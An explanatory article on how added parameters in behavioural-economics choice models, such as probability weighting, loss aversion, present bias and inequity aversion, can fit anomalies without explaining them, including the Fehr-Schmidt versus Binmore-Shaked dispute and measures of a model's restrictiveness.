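# Overfitting in preference models: when added terms fit anomalies without explaining them

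## Choice models, anomalies and fitted parameters

A preference model is a formula that predicts what a person will choose. Economists and psychologists estimate such formulas from choice data, which record the option people picked or the sure amount they judged equal to a gamble. When people keep making choices that the formula rules out, researchers often add a term, a new component with one or more adjustable numbers (parameters). The expanded formula can always fit the old data at least as well as before, but a term can improve the fit without explaining why people choose as they do. The same problem arises for reward models, which are learned functions that score outcomes or answers to reproduce human choices.

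### Expected utility and the logit choice rule

Most repairs to models of risky choice start from expected utility theory. An option in this theory is a gamble, a list of outcomes $x_i$ with probabilities $p_i$. A utility function $u$ attaches a number to each outcome, and the person picks the gamble with the highest value of

$$U = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

A common utility function is $u(x) = x^{\alpha}$, where the parameter $\alpha$ sets the curvature. At $\alpha = 1$, only the average payoff counts. Below 1, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the person is averse to risk. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an even chance of $100 or nothing has a utility of $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$, the same as a certain $25. This amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the person judges as good as the gamble, and it is well below the average payoff of $50.

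Some experimenters ask people outright for a gamble's certainty equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, inferred it from choices instead. Their computer showed 25 graduate students a gamble beside seven sure amounts and asked them to choose between the gamble and each amount. It then offered seven more amounts, closer together, around the point where the student had switched. They took the certainty equivalent to be the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest one the student refused.

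Even with this much care the answers were noisy. Across students, certainty equivalents for the same gamble in two different sessions correlated at only 0.55 on average. A theory that names one best option has no room for someone who takes A on Monday and B on Thursday, so modellers add a choice rule. A standard one is the logit choice rule:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu\,[U(A) - U(B)]}}.$$

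The parameter $\mu$ is the person's sensitivity to differences in utility. At $\mu = 0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\mu$ is large they almost always choose the option with higher utility. If A's utility is one unit higher than B's, the person picks A 73% of the time at $\mu = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\mu = 3$. The rule thus links unobservable utilities to observable choice frequencies.

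### Four anomalies and the terms added for them

An anomaly is a repeatable pattern of choice that violates a stated baseline model. The baseline has to be stated because a pattern that violates one model may be consistent with another, and the four best-known anomalies don't all violate the same model.

**Probability weighting.** In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais challenged expected utility by arguing that the step from a probability of 0.99 to certainty matters more to people than the step from 0.10 to 0.11. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a pair of problems of this type, with payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that paid $25,000 if the index fell or gained less than 30 points, nothing if it gained 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it gained more. The second problem removed the $25,000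 that both options paid if the index fell or gained less than 30 points, and 77% preferred the bet with the $75,000 prize.

Switching like this violates expected utility. Within each problem, a gain under 30 points contributes the same amount to both options, so it cancels, and the remaining comparison is identical in the two problems. This holds for any utility function and any beliefs about the Dow Jones, yet 53% of the managers switched. The closely related common-ratio pattern, in which people change their choice when all the chances of winning shrink by the same factor, also violates expected utility.

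The usual repair replaces each stated probability $p$ with a decision weight $w(p)$:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the weights equal the probabilities. At lower values, down to those that experimenters typically estimate, the function overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median $\gamma$ of 0.61 for gains, which gives a probability of 0.01 a weight of about 0.055 and a probability of 0.5 a weight of about 0.42. The function also reproduces Allais's observation, since raising a probability from 0.99 to 1 adds about 0.088 to the decision weight, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds about 0.009.

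**Loss aversion.** People are reluctant to take mixed gambles, those with both a possible gain and a possible loss, even at fair odds. The median student in the same experiment wanted a chance at $202 before accepting an equal chance of losing $100. Any concave utility function (one that flattens out as money increases) predicts that people will refuse fair bets, so the refusal is not an anomaly in itself. The anomaly appears when all the amounts are raised slightly. In one comparison of even-chance gambles, students wanted $2.07 of extra prize for each extra dollar of loss. When the experimenters added $70 to all the fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose anything, the figure fell to $0.97. If people valued their total wealth along a smooth curve, the added $70 should have made almost no difference.

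The repair measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and multiplies the losses:

$$v(x) = x^{\alpha} \text{ for } x \ge 0, \qquad v(x) = -\lambda\,(-x)^{\alpha} \text{ for } x < 0.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ a loss counts as much as an equal gain, and above 1 it counts more. Tversky and Kahneman found a median $\lambda$ of 2.25. They let the exponent differ between gains and losses, but the median was 0.88 for both.

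Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which they introduced in that paper, joins the two terms:

$$V = \sum_i \pi_i\,v(x_i), \qquad \pi_i = w^{+}(p_i + \dots + p_n) - w^{+}(p_{i+1} + \dots + p_n) \text{ for gains}.$$

Cumulative prospect theory ranks outcomes from worst to best. The weight on a gain is $w^{+}$ applied to the chance of winning at least that much, minus $w^{+}$ applied to the chance of winning more. For example, suppose a player rolls a die and wins its face value in dollars if the number is even, but loses that amount if it is odd. The weight on winning $4 is then $w^{+}(1/3) - w^{+}(1/6)$. The weight on a loss is calculated the same way from the chances of losing at least that much and of losing more, using a separate function $w^{-}$ (median $\gamma$ of 0.69). This method keeps the model from ranking one gamble above another that gives a better chance of reaching every level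 of payoff, which can happen when a model weights each probability separately.

Tversky and Kahneman were wary of their parameter estimates for cumulative prospect theory, so they based their case on qualitative patterns and offered the fitted numbers as a compact description. Unless researchers assume particular shapes for the theory's value and weighting curves, it has too many parameters to estimate for one person. But once they assume those shapes, they can no longer test the theory separately from them.

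**Present bias.** *The Reality of Homo sapiens*, a textbook chapter on behavioural economics, gives an example that it credits to a 1981 experiment by Richard Thaler. Most people offered *The Reality of Homo sapiens* version of the choice, one apple today or two tomorrow, take the one today. Ask them about one apple in a year or two in a year and a day, and many prefer to wait. The baseline here is exponential discounting, which multiplies the utility of anything $t$ days away by $\delta^t$. One day's delay then costs the same proportion whenever it falls, so the preference can't reverse. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), borrowed a formula from a 1968 model of altruism between generations and applied it to one person over time:

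$$U_t = u(c_t) + \beta \sum_{\tau \ge 1} \delta^{\tau} u(c_{t+\tau}),$$

where $c_t$ is what the person consumes in period $t$. The parameter $\beta$ marks down everything that isn't immediate, and $\beta = 1$ brings back the baseline. Successive periods get weights of $1, \beta\delta, \beta\delta^2$ and so on, which makes the first delay expensive and every later one cheap. If utility is proportional to apples and $\delta$ is close to 1, any $\beta$ below one half reproduces both of the apple choices.

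**Inequity aversion.** In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share $s$ of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way. If not, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this offers next to nothing. But in the experiments surveyed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999), roughly 60 to 80% of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50% of the money, only 3% gave less than 20%, and responders often rejected low offers. The pattern held in Indonesia with three months' income at stake.

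Their repair subtracts something from a player's own payoff $x_i$ whenever the other player's payoff $x_j$ differs from it:

$$U_i = x_i - a\,\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - b\,\max(x_i - x_j,\,0).$$

The parameter $a$ ($\alpha$ in their notation) is the cost of being behind, and $b$ (their $\beta$) is the cost of being ahead. They assume that $b$ is no larger than $a$ and lies between 0 and 1. Accepting a share $s$ below one half gives the responder $s - a(1 - 2s)$ and rejecting gives zero, so the responder rejects whenever $s < a/(1 + 2a)$. The cut-off is 20% of the money when $a = 1/3$ and 30% when $a = 0.75$.

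### Fitting the parameters

Researchers usually set these numbers by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose someone faces the same pair of options ten times and picks A seven times. If the chance of picking A is $p$, the probability of that sequence is $p^7(1-p)^3$, which peaks at $p = 0.7$. Under the logit rule, $\mu$ times the utility difference must then equal $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. With many different options, a computer does the same calculation by multiplying the probabilities of all the choices, or more conveniently adding their logarithms, and searching for the parameters that give the largest result.

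Researchers usually fit models of certainty equivalents by minimising the squared gap between predicted and reported amounts, which is the same as maximum likelihood if the errors are normally distributed with constant variance. *How Flexible is that Functional Form* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) uses squared error for certainty equivalents and log-likelihood for predictions of how often people choose each action in a game.

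Each added term drops out of the model at a particular parameter value ($\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 1$, or $a = b = 0$). Fixing a parameter at that value gives a smaller model, which statisticians describe as nested in the larger one. The larger model can make every prediction the smaller one can, and others, so its best fit to the sample is never worse. The two fit equally well only if the best estimate is exactly the value at which the term drops out, which almost never happens in real data.

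A better fit can mean little, as the ten choices show. A model in which the person has no preference fixes $p$ at 0.5 and has a log-likelihood of −6.93. Fitting $p$ to the seven-to-three split raises this to −6.11. But someone choosing by coin toss would get a split at least that uneven about one time in three.

### Fitting noise and lacking content

"Overfitting" usually means fitting accidental features of a sample, which makes predictions for new data worse. The seven-to-three split is a small example. More data corrects the problem. After a thousand choices, the coin-tosser's share of A will be close to one half, and the estimated preference will be close to zero. Without a larger sample, researchers can use cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. A parameter that has captured only noise tends to predict the held-out data poorly.

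People also use "overfitting" for a different fault, which more data does not correct. A model may have little empirical content, meaning that it rules out few possible observations, and so would have fitted almost any stable pattern of choice.

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) used 8,906 certainty equivalents that 179 students in Zurich gave for 50 gambles. It built a lookup table that stores the average answer for each gamble as its prediction. With about 178 answers per gamble, the averages contain little noise, and the table predicted held-out answers with a lower average error than either expected utility or cumulative prospect theory (CPT). But the table doesn't explain how people value risk, because it could store any other fifty averages equally well and it can't predict the value of a fifty-first gamble. CPT came close to the table's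 accuracy, and the paper left open whether this was because CPT matches real behaviour or because it is flexible enough to imitate the table on many data sets.

Cross-validation can't settle that question. Fudenberg and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that guards against overfitting tend to favour increasingly flexible models as samples grow. They propose measuring a model's restrictiveness, which is how badly it fits randomly generated data relative to a baseline. This report covers both fitting noise and lacking content, and a model can have either problem without the other.

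An added term can make testable predictions. Under inequity aversion, a responder never rejects an equal split, however large $a$ and $b$ are. Fehr and Schmidt also analysed a market game in which nine proposers bid against one another and a single responder can accept only the highest offer. They proved that for every permitted value of $a$ and $b$, the bidding should drive the responder's share up to the whole sum, as it would among selfish players. Alvin Roth and colleagues had run this game in four countries in 1991, and in each country play reached that outcome after five or six rounds. If the winning offers had settled near one half, no permitted values of $a$ and $b$ could have made the model fit.

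## How an added term can fit an anomaly without explaining it

The market game was a test that Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion could have failed. Many added terms never undergo such a test, because a researcher can build a term around the choices the old model got wrong. Three choice problems from Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979), the first version of their theory, show how easily this happens.

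### Two bonuses for three choices

Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to make a hypothetical choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them chose the sure 3,000. They also offered a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, which is the same problem with both chances of winning cut to a quarter. In this version, 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

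This is the common-ratio pattern, and no utility function can fit it. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, then taking the sure amount means

$$u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000).$$

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives $0.25\,u(3000) > 0.2\,u(4000)$, so the same person should also take the 25% chance of 3,000. Most people instead chose the 20% chance of 4,000.

Another of their problems offered a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000, or 5 for sure. Of 72 people, 72% took the long shot.

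Suppose a modeller starts with linear utility, which assumes that people compare average payoffs. This baseline correctly predicts the choice in the scaled-down problem, where the averages are 800 and 750. It wrongly predicts that people will prefer the gamble to the sure 3,000, because the gamble is worth 3,200 on average. It also predicts indifference about the long shot, where both options are worth 5 on average.

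An obvious repair is a certainty bonus, an amount $c$ that the modeller adds to the value of any sure payment. If $c$ is above 200, the sure 3,000 beats the gamble, and the model still predicts the majority choice in the scaled-down problem because nothing in it is certain. The bonus sounds psychologically plausible, since people do seem to like certainty. But it also applies to the sure 5, which is now worth more than 205, and most people turned that down. So the modeller adds a long-shot bonus $d$, larger than $c$, for any gamble with less than a 1% chance of winning. The model now fits all three majority choices, but the modeller has added one parameter for each misfit and also picked the 1% threshold by hand.

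The bonuses imply implausible choices. Someone with these preferences would take 1 pound for sure over a 99% chance of 200, and the one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 over an even chance of 400. These implications don't hurt the fit, because nobody asked about those gambles.

When Kahneman and Tversky turned the gains into losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, and 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. The model with bonuses predicts the opposite preference in both cases. The modeller could fit these results by giving losses their own bonuses with the opposite sign, but this would add two more parameters.

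### One curve for the same choices

Drazen Prelec proposed a different repair in *The Probability Weighting Function* (1998). It is a one-parameter alternative to the weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman used:

$$w(p) = \exp\!\left(-(-\ln p)^{g}\right).$$

Like their $\gamma$, $g$ has no effect at 1. Below 1, the curve switches from overweighting to underweighting at a probability of about 0.37.

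With linear utility, the model predicts a choice of the sure 3,000 if $4000\,w(0.8) < 3000$, so $w(0.8)$ must be below 0.75. This is true for any $g$ below about 0.83. The model predicts the other two choices correctly for any $g$ below 1, so a single value of $g$ below about 0.83 fits all three. The last column uses $g = 0.65$, which is typical of experimental estimates.

| Options | Majority choice | Average payoffs | With two bonuses | With weighting, $g = 0.65$ |
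|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure, or 4,000 at 0.80 | 3,000 for sure (80%) | 3,000 and 3,200 | 3,000 + $c$ and 3,200 | 3,000 and 2,743 |
| 3,000 at 0.25, or 4,000 at 0.20 | 4,000 at 0.20 (65%) | 750 and 800 | 750 and 800 | 871 and 1,024 |
| 5 for sure, or 5,000 at 0.001 | 5,000 at 0.001 (72%) | 5 and 5 | 5 + $c$ and 5 + $d$ | 5 and 149 |

The same curve, applied to losses, also correctly predicts the choices in the two loss problems. An 80% chance of losing 4,000 counts as a loss of 2,743, which is better than losing 3,000, and the small risk of losing 5,000 counts as a loss of 149, which is worse than losing 5.

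The exponent 0.65 is enough to reverse the preference between the two gambles. Cutting both chances of winning by the same factor adds the same amount to $-\ln p$ for each gamble, so the gap between the two values stays at 0.22. The values are 0 and 0.22 in the original problem and 1.39 and 1.61 in the scaled-down one. Raising them to the power 0.65 widens the first gap to 0.38 and narrows the second to 0.13. The chance of 4,000 therefore gets 69% of the weight of the chance of 3,000 in the original problem and 88% in the scaled-down one. The gamble on 4,000 is preferred whenever that figure is above 75%.

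The bonuses would work better if they were proportional, raising the value of a sure payment by some percentage and the value of a long shot by a larger one. This would remove the silly consequences and handle the losses as well. But a proportional bonus for certainty is equivalent to a lower weight on everything uncertain, so the improved model is itself a probability weighting function, with one level for long shots and another for ordinary gambles, each set separately by the modeller. On Prelec's curve, $g$ fixes the weights at 0.001, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.80 all at once, so a researcher who adjusts it to fit one problem can't adjust it separately for the others.

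### A choice that separates them

So far both models fit every majority choice among the gains, and more answers to the same three questions wouldn't tell them apart. A choice between 3,000 at a probability of 0.98 and 4,000 at 0.784 could. The ratio of the probabilities is still 0.8, but neither option is certain. The bonuses, fixed or proportional, therefore drop out, and the bonus model predicts that people will take the 4,000, which is worth 3,136 on average against 2,940. With $g = 0.65$, weighting makes the 3,000 worth about 2,772 and the 4,000 about 2,684, so the weighting model predicts that they will take the safer gamble.

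The models also predict different switching points. With a certainty bonus, people switch to the 4,000 as soon as the chance of the 3,000 drops below 100%, whereas with weighting at 0.65 they stay with the 3,000 until its chance falls to about 95%.

A modeller has to fix $g$ before giving people the new problem. Values between roughly 0.77 and 0.83 fit the original three problems but predict that people will choose the riskier gamble, the 4,000, in the new one. Someone who saw people choose it could therefore move $g$ to 0.8 and claim to have expected that result.

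Weighting might well predict choices less accurately than the two bonuses. In a related test, *Three Variants on the Allais Example* (1989), John Conlisk shifted Allais's gambles slightly so that none of them offered a certainty. Violations of expected utility became rarer and no longer leaned in one direction, which is closer to what a certainty bonus predicts than to what a smooth curve does. Weighting may also overvalue long shots. At $g = 0.65$ and with linear utility, it values a ticket with an average payoff of 5 pounds at a sure 149 pounds, and an experimenter could test whether people value it that highly. Under the two bonuses, the ticket's certainty equivalent is $5 + d - c$, so they could fit any answer above 5 pounds.

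To explain an anomaly in this sense, a term must do two things besides fit it. It must cover several patterns that would otherwise each need their own term, and once its parameter is set, it must make a prediction that could easily turn out false. Prelec's curve meets both conditions and may still be wrong. Coverage alone isn't enough, because a sufficiently flexible term covers everything. Risky predictions alone aren't enough either, since the fixed certainty bonus makes many absurd ones, such as that people will choose 1 pound for sure over a 99% chance of 200.

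### Critics and defenders of added terms

George Stigler and Gary Becker made the classic case against such repairs in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). An economist faced with puzzling behaviour can always say that people's tastes differ or have changed. Stigler and Becker thought such appeals had explained nothing important, because anyone can invent a taste to match any behaviour. Their rule was to hold tastes fixed and look for differences in incomes and prices, with price broadly defined. On this account, someone may listen to more and more music without growing fonder of it, because past listening has built up their skill. An hour of music now gives them more enjoyment, which lowers the price of enjoyment in this broad sense. But listening skill is also invisible, and an economist who never measures it can adjust it as freely as a taste.

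In *Advancing Beyond Advances in Behavioral Economics* (2006), Drew Fudenberg was sympathetic to behavioural economics but thought that it had too many models with too few applications each. He asked for more work on the models' foundations and for explanations that covered a wider range of behaviour. In the same year, he and David Levine published a model in which using self-control reduces a person's utility. They used it to account for both impatience about immediate rewards and people's surprising caution over small gambles, two patterns that modellers usually handle with separate terms.

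Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, go further and object to the whole method, describing the history of risky choice theory as a "repair program". The theory first assumed that people maximise average payoffs, but the St Petersburg paradox describes a gamble with an infinite average payoff that hardly anyone would pay much for. Daniel Bernoulli repaired the theory by transforming the payoffs. Allais's problems then showed choices that the repaired theory couldn't account for, and prospect theory repaired it again by transforming the probabilities. Each version kept the assumption that people weight every outcome and add up the results.

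Berg and Gigerenzer first object that such models are unrealistic. Behavioural economists promise to describe people more accurately than standard economics does, but an added term makes the calculation harder, and there is little evidence that anyone performs it. Someone with inequity-averse preferences would have to score every available option for their own payoff, for being ahead and for being behind, then weight the scores, add them and pick the option with the highest total. Berg and Gigerenzer call this an "as-if" model, after Milton Friedman's argument that a theory can be good even if people only behave as if it were true. Adding up terms also implies that more of one thing can always offset a loss of another. In their example, a utility function for ice cream and time with one's grandmother normally implies that enough ice cream would make up for losing nearly all of that time.

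They also think that the explanations are circular. When people reject low offers in the ultimatum game, the modeller uses those rejections to estimate non-zero weights on the fairness terms, then attributes the rejections to "social preferences". Since an extra parameter always improves the fit, they want to see predictions instead. On 100 pairs of gambles, cumulative prospect theory matched 99% of majority choices when the researchers chose its parameters to fit them, but only 75% with the parameters Tversky and Kahneman had published in 1992.

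Matthew Rabin gives the fullest defence of added terms in *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics* (2013), where he recommends what he calls portable extensions of existing models. The new model should include the old one as a special case and apply across settings, using variables that economists already measure or could measure. Researchers can then compare the two models directly, and they cannot invent a new assumption for each application.

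Rabin gave his reasons in an earlier lecture, *A Perspective on Psychology and Economics* (2002), which argued that an extension should keep what the standard model gets right. The standard model predicts that people save, and that they save more if they expect a longer retirement. A model with imperfect self-control predicts this too, but it also allows people to save too little, and it predicts that the same person may hold a lot of savings they can't easily withdraw and very little that they can. This last pattern helps justify Laibson's present-bias parameter because nobody added the parameter to explain it, much as the losses helped justify weighting.

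Berg and Gigerenzer grant that nesting allows a clean statistical test of the old model, but this doesn't test the new one. Rejecting $c = 0$ shows that average payoffs are a poor model of choice, which would be true even if certainty had nothing to do with it. Rabin's conditions don't exclude the bonuses either, because the model with bonuses contains the linear model at $c = d = 0$ and applies to any gamble using only its payoffs and probabilities. The case against the bonuses is that they do badly when $c$ and $d$ have to keep their values in new problems. Portability therefore restrains only a modeller who carries over the values of $c$ and $d$ along with the formula.

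A separate complaint is that these models are unrealistic. People don't calculate the negative logarithm of a probability and raise it to the power 0.65 when they choose, so Prelec's curve is as much an as-if model as the bonuses are. Neither model explains what goes on in people's minds, but the curve is better for predicting choices if its predictions hold up.

### The dispute over inequity aversion

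In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, each person has their own $a$ (how much they dislike having less than others) and $b$ (how much they dislike having more). To predict how a group will behave, a researcher must specify how these values are distributed across the population. Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, objected that the theory therefore has infinitely many parameters and, depending on their values, can predict anything from cut-throat competition to full cooperation.

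Fehr and Schmidt took their values from the ultimatum game. The lowest offer someone accepts gives their $a$, and the offers people make give a rough idea of $b$. They used published evidence to construct a population of four types, then tested whether the same population would behave as real people had in four other games: two market games and two in which players contribute to a common pot, one where they can punish each other and one where they can't. They called this test "rather crude" and asked for new experiments.

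They later used the theory in three papers on work contracts, written between 2004 and 2008, two with other co-authors. The population in those papers was different.

| $a$ | $b$ | Share in the 1999 paper | Share in the contract papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 30% | – |
| 1 | 0.6 | 30% | – |
| 2 | 0.6 | – | 40% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 10% | – |

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used this literature as their case study in calling for higher standards. They accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the parameters whenever new data required it. Berg and Gigerenzer quote an earlier draft in which Binmore and Shaked accept that a theorist may fit a theory to existing data. But they say that before applying the theory, the theorist should state where it is supposed to hold and predict data that weren't used to fit it.

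Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that the second population was a simplification. The contract experiments had several stages, and the players didn't know each other's types. Even with two types, each paper needed an appendix of 10 to 20 pages to solve the game. They had said in print that they were simplifying, and they used the same two types in all three papers, although separate values for each paper would have fitted better. They also denied ever claiming that the ultimatum game determined a single population, since it only had to be consistent with one.

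The table gives them some support. The share of people with $b = 0.6$ is 40% in both versions, and an $a$ of 2 is close to the average of the two types that it replaces. But the two versions give quite different predictions for the ultimatum game, which Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the 1999 population to match. With the cut-off for rejection at $a/(1 + 2a)$, 70% of people in the 1999 population would refuse an offer of one fifth, but only 40% of those in the contract papers would. For an offer of 35%, the numbers are 10% and 40%. This doesn't prove that they were fitting the new data, but it does make success in the contract experiments only weak evidence for the original numbers.

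Fehr and Schmidt's better argument is that some results don't depend on the model's numbers. One of the contract papers compared trust contracts, where an employer pays a generous wage in advance and hopes for effort, with bonus contracts, where the employer may pay a voluntary bonus afterwards. Fehr and Schmidt report a proof that bonus contracts should do better for every mix of fair and selfish people, and they did better in the experiment. The predictions that did rely on the two types were only partly accurate. Average effort was 5.2, against a predicted 5.4, and the average wage was 15.0, exactly as predicted, but the average bonus was 10.4, against a predicted 6.2.

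Fehr and Schmidt's reply is less convincing on the common-pot game with punishment. Binmore and Shaked pointed out that contributions depend on whether people play with the same partners throughout or with strangers, and that Fehr and Schmidt had used the version with more cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt answered that this doesn't matter to the theory because, if enough players are willing to punish, the game has equilibria at every level of contribution from nothing to everything. Lower contributions therefore wouldn't contradict the model. That is true, but the same freedom, which Shaked had complained about, means that higher contributions don't support the model either.

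Fehr and Schmidt made a similar complaint about their critics, Binmore and Shaked. "A theoretical approach that is consistent with any outcome explains nothing", they wrote, a principle both sides could accept. Binmore and Shaked favoured explaining the results by social norms, with the framing of an experiment triggering one norm or another. But they didn't list the norms or say which framing triggers which, so they could find a norm to fit almost any result.

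Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, called Binmore and Shaked's critique of Fehr and Schmidt deeply flawed. In a rejoinder to both replies, Binmore and Shaked said that nobody had refuted any of their facts and that the only question left was whether it is scientific to proceed like this. They added that they also regarded social preferences and norms as real and neglected.

### The same people in four games

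In most of this argument, researchers compared how one group behaved in the ultimatum game with how another group behaved in something else, and asked whether a single population could have produced both results. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same people play four games to check whether someone who is inequity-averse in one game is also inequity-averse in the others.

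The researchers recruited 72 people at Royal Holloway, near London, none of them economists. Each person played every game once, in both roles where there were two, and learned nothing about the other players' choices until the end. One game, drawn at random, then determined their pay. The researchers excluded 11 people whose answers gave no clear value for $a$ or $b$, which left 61.

Blanco and colleagues estimated $a$ from the ultimatum game, in which players said which offers they would accept out of £20. Someone who accepts £6 and rejects £5 is indifferent at around £5.50, where the gap between the players is £9. The payoff there, $5.5 - 9a$, is zero when $a$ is about 0.61. They estimated $b$ from a modified dictator game, in which each player chose 21 times between keeping £20 while the other player got nothing, and an equal outcome that ran from £0 each to £20 each. Keeping everything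 is worth $20 - 20b$, so someone who switches to equality at about £10.50 each has a $b$ of 0.475.

The values of $a$ were close to Fehr and Schmidt's. Blanco and colleagues found 31, 33, 23 and 13% of people in the ranges that correspond to Fehr and Schmidt's four types, compared with 30, 30, 30 and 10% in the 1999 population. The values of $b$ matched less well, with 56% of people at 0.5 or above instead of 40%. Two of Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions about individuals also failed. They assumed that $b$ is never larger than $a$, but it was larger for 23 of the 61 people. They also assumed that people with a high $a$ tend to have a high $b$, but the correlation was −0.03.

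Blanco and colleagues then used these values to predict choices in the other roles and games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who gives away another £1 narrows the gap between the players by £2. This is worth doing if $b$ is above one half, so anyone with a $b$ that high should offer an equal split. There were 33 such people, and 29 people offered an equal split. This is a good prediction about the group, and the difference between the two numbers is well within chance.

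Many people with a higher $b$ did not offer an equal split, and many with a lower $b$ did. Of the 33 with a higher $b$, only 18 (55%) split equally, compared with 11 of the 26 (42%) with a lower $b$, whom the model allowed to offer less. If $b$ had nothing to do with offers, about 16 of the 33 would still have split equally.

In the public-good game, the model again predicted about how many people would contribute nothing, but not which people. Two players with £10 each decided how much to put into a common pot, and every pound in the pot paid £0.70 to both of them. Contributing £1 therefore costs a player 30p and closes the gap by £1 if they are ahead, so nobody with a $b$ below 0.3 should contribute. There were 20 such people, and 17 people in total contributed nothing. But 13 of the 20 (65%) put money in, compared with 76% of everyone else, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

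These tests are complicated by the fact that what a player should do also depends on what they expect from the other player, but such beliefs don't account for the theory's failures. If the players had known the true spread of $a$ and $b$, the model implies that all of them should have offered an equal split and none should have contributed to the pot. More than half did not offer an equal split, and 44 of the 61 contributed.

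The sample is small, and a single choice is a noisy measure of anyone's preferences. The 13-point difference in equal splits has a margin of error of about 25 points, so a moderate link between $b$ and offers could have gone undetected. Noise would also weaken any correlation between games, even if people's preferences were stable. In one case the model did have some power to predict what individuals would do, although it failed there for the group.

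Blanco and colleagues also pooled everyone's choices and estimated one $a$, one $b$ and one parameter for random error by maximum likelihood. All three were significantly different from zero. Someone who saw only those estimates would conclude that both fairness terms belong in the model. But Blanco and colleagues think the model captures different motives in different games, and that people with one of these motives aren't especially likely to have the others.

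## Measuring what a model rules out

A good fit is better evidence for a model that could easily have fitted badly. In *Properties for a Measure of Predictive Success* (1991), the economist Reinhard Selten turned this idea into a score:

$$\text{predictive success} = \text{hit rate} - \text{area}.$$

A theory's score is its hit rate minus its area. The hit rate is the share of observations that agree with the theory, and the area is the share of all possible observations that would agree with it. A theory that allows everything scores zero because both shares are 1. Other theories also score about zero if people choose at random, because random choices agree with a theory about as often as its area implies.

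### Counting the patterns a theory allows

The two Allais problems that Tversky and Kahneman gave to money managers show how the score works. Two choices between two options make four possible patterns. Expected utility allows the two patterns without a switch, so its area is 0.5. But 53% of the managers switched, so the theory's hit rate was at most 0.47 and its score at most −0.03, slightly below the 0 expected if the managers had chosen at random.

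A rival theory that also allowed the usual switch towards the bet would have an area of 0.75, because it would allow three of the four patterns. The pattern it rules out includes choosing the safer option in the second problem. Only 23% of the managers chose that option, so the theory's hit rate is at least 0.77 and its score is at least 0.02. This is higher than expected utility's score, but the theory could never score above 0.25, even with a perfect hit rate.

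Selten's score counts every error in choice as a failure of the theory. David Harless and Colin Camerer allowed for errors in a 1994 paper, which Camerer (1998) summarises in *Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Making*. An experiment with $k$ choices between pairs of gambles has $2^k$ possible patterns, and each theory allows some of them. Harless and Camerer assumed that everyone's true preferences follow an allowed pattern, but that people sometimes pick the wrong option. They estimated the error rate and the share of people whose true preferences follow each pattern.

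A theory that allows for mistakes still rules out some patterns of choice. If expected utility is true and mistakes are equally likely in both Allais problems, people should switch in one direction as often as in the other. Among the money managers, the share choosing the safer option fell by 45 percentage points between the two problems. Far more of them therefore switched towards the bet than away from it, which random mistakes of this kind can't explain.

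Harless and Camerer scored each theory by its likelihood, minus a penalty for every pattern it allowed, and added up the scores over 23 data sets with more than 2,000 choices. They varied the size of the penalty and listed the theories that came out best at some size, a list Camerer calls a menu. When both gambles in a pair had the same possible outcomes, the menu contained expected value, expected utility, the original prospect theory and "mixed fanning", a permissive theory in which aversion to risk first rises and then falls as the gambles get better. When the outcomes differed, expected utility was not on the menu. Camerer concluded that in those cases anyone who likes expected utility for its simplicity should use expected value instead.

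This result applies to pooled data. Studies that fit each person separately usually find that expected utility best describes a large minority of people. Camerer points out that both findings can be true, since a population in which only half the people weight probabilities will still show some weighting on average. He adds that most of the individual studies used few gambles with small probabilities, where expected utility does worst.

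### Why near misses matter

Counting patterns works for a handful of either-or choices. When the answers are amounts of money, few models fit exactly, and the area can be misleading. Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate the problem in the published version of their paper on restrictiveness (*Review of Economics and Statistics*, January 2026).

They imagine an experiment that produces two numbers between 0 and 1, so every possible result is a point in a square. One model allows only results where the second number is larger than the first. Another divides the square into a grid and allows every other cell, like the black squares of a chessboard. Both models allow half of the square, an area of 0.5, but a result of 0.9 and 0.1 is far from anything the first model allows, whereas every result is close to one that the chessboard model allows.

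So they measure the distance from the data to the model's closest prediction. For random points in the square, the average distance to the first model is 0.118, compared with 0.383 for a baseline that always predicts the centre. The model's restrictiveness is the ratio of these two distances, which they estimate at about 0.30. The chessboard's restrictiveness is only about 0.02.

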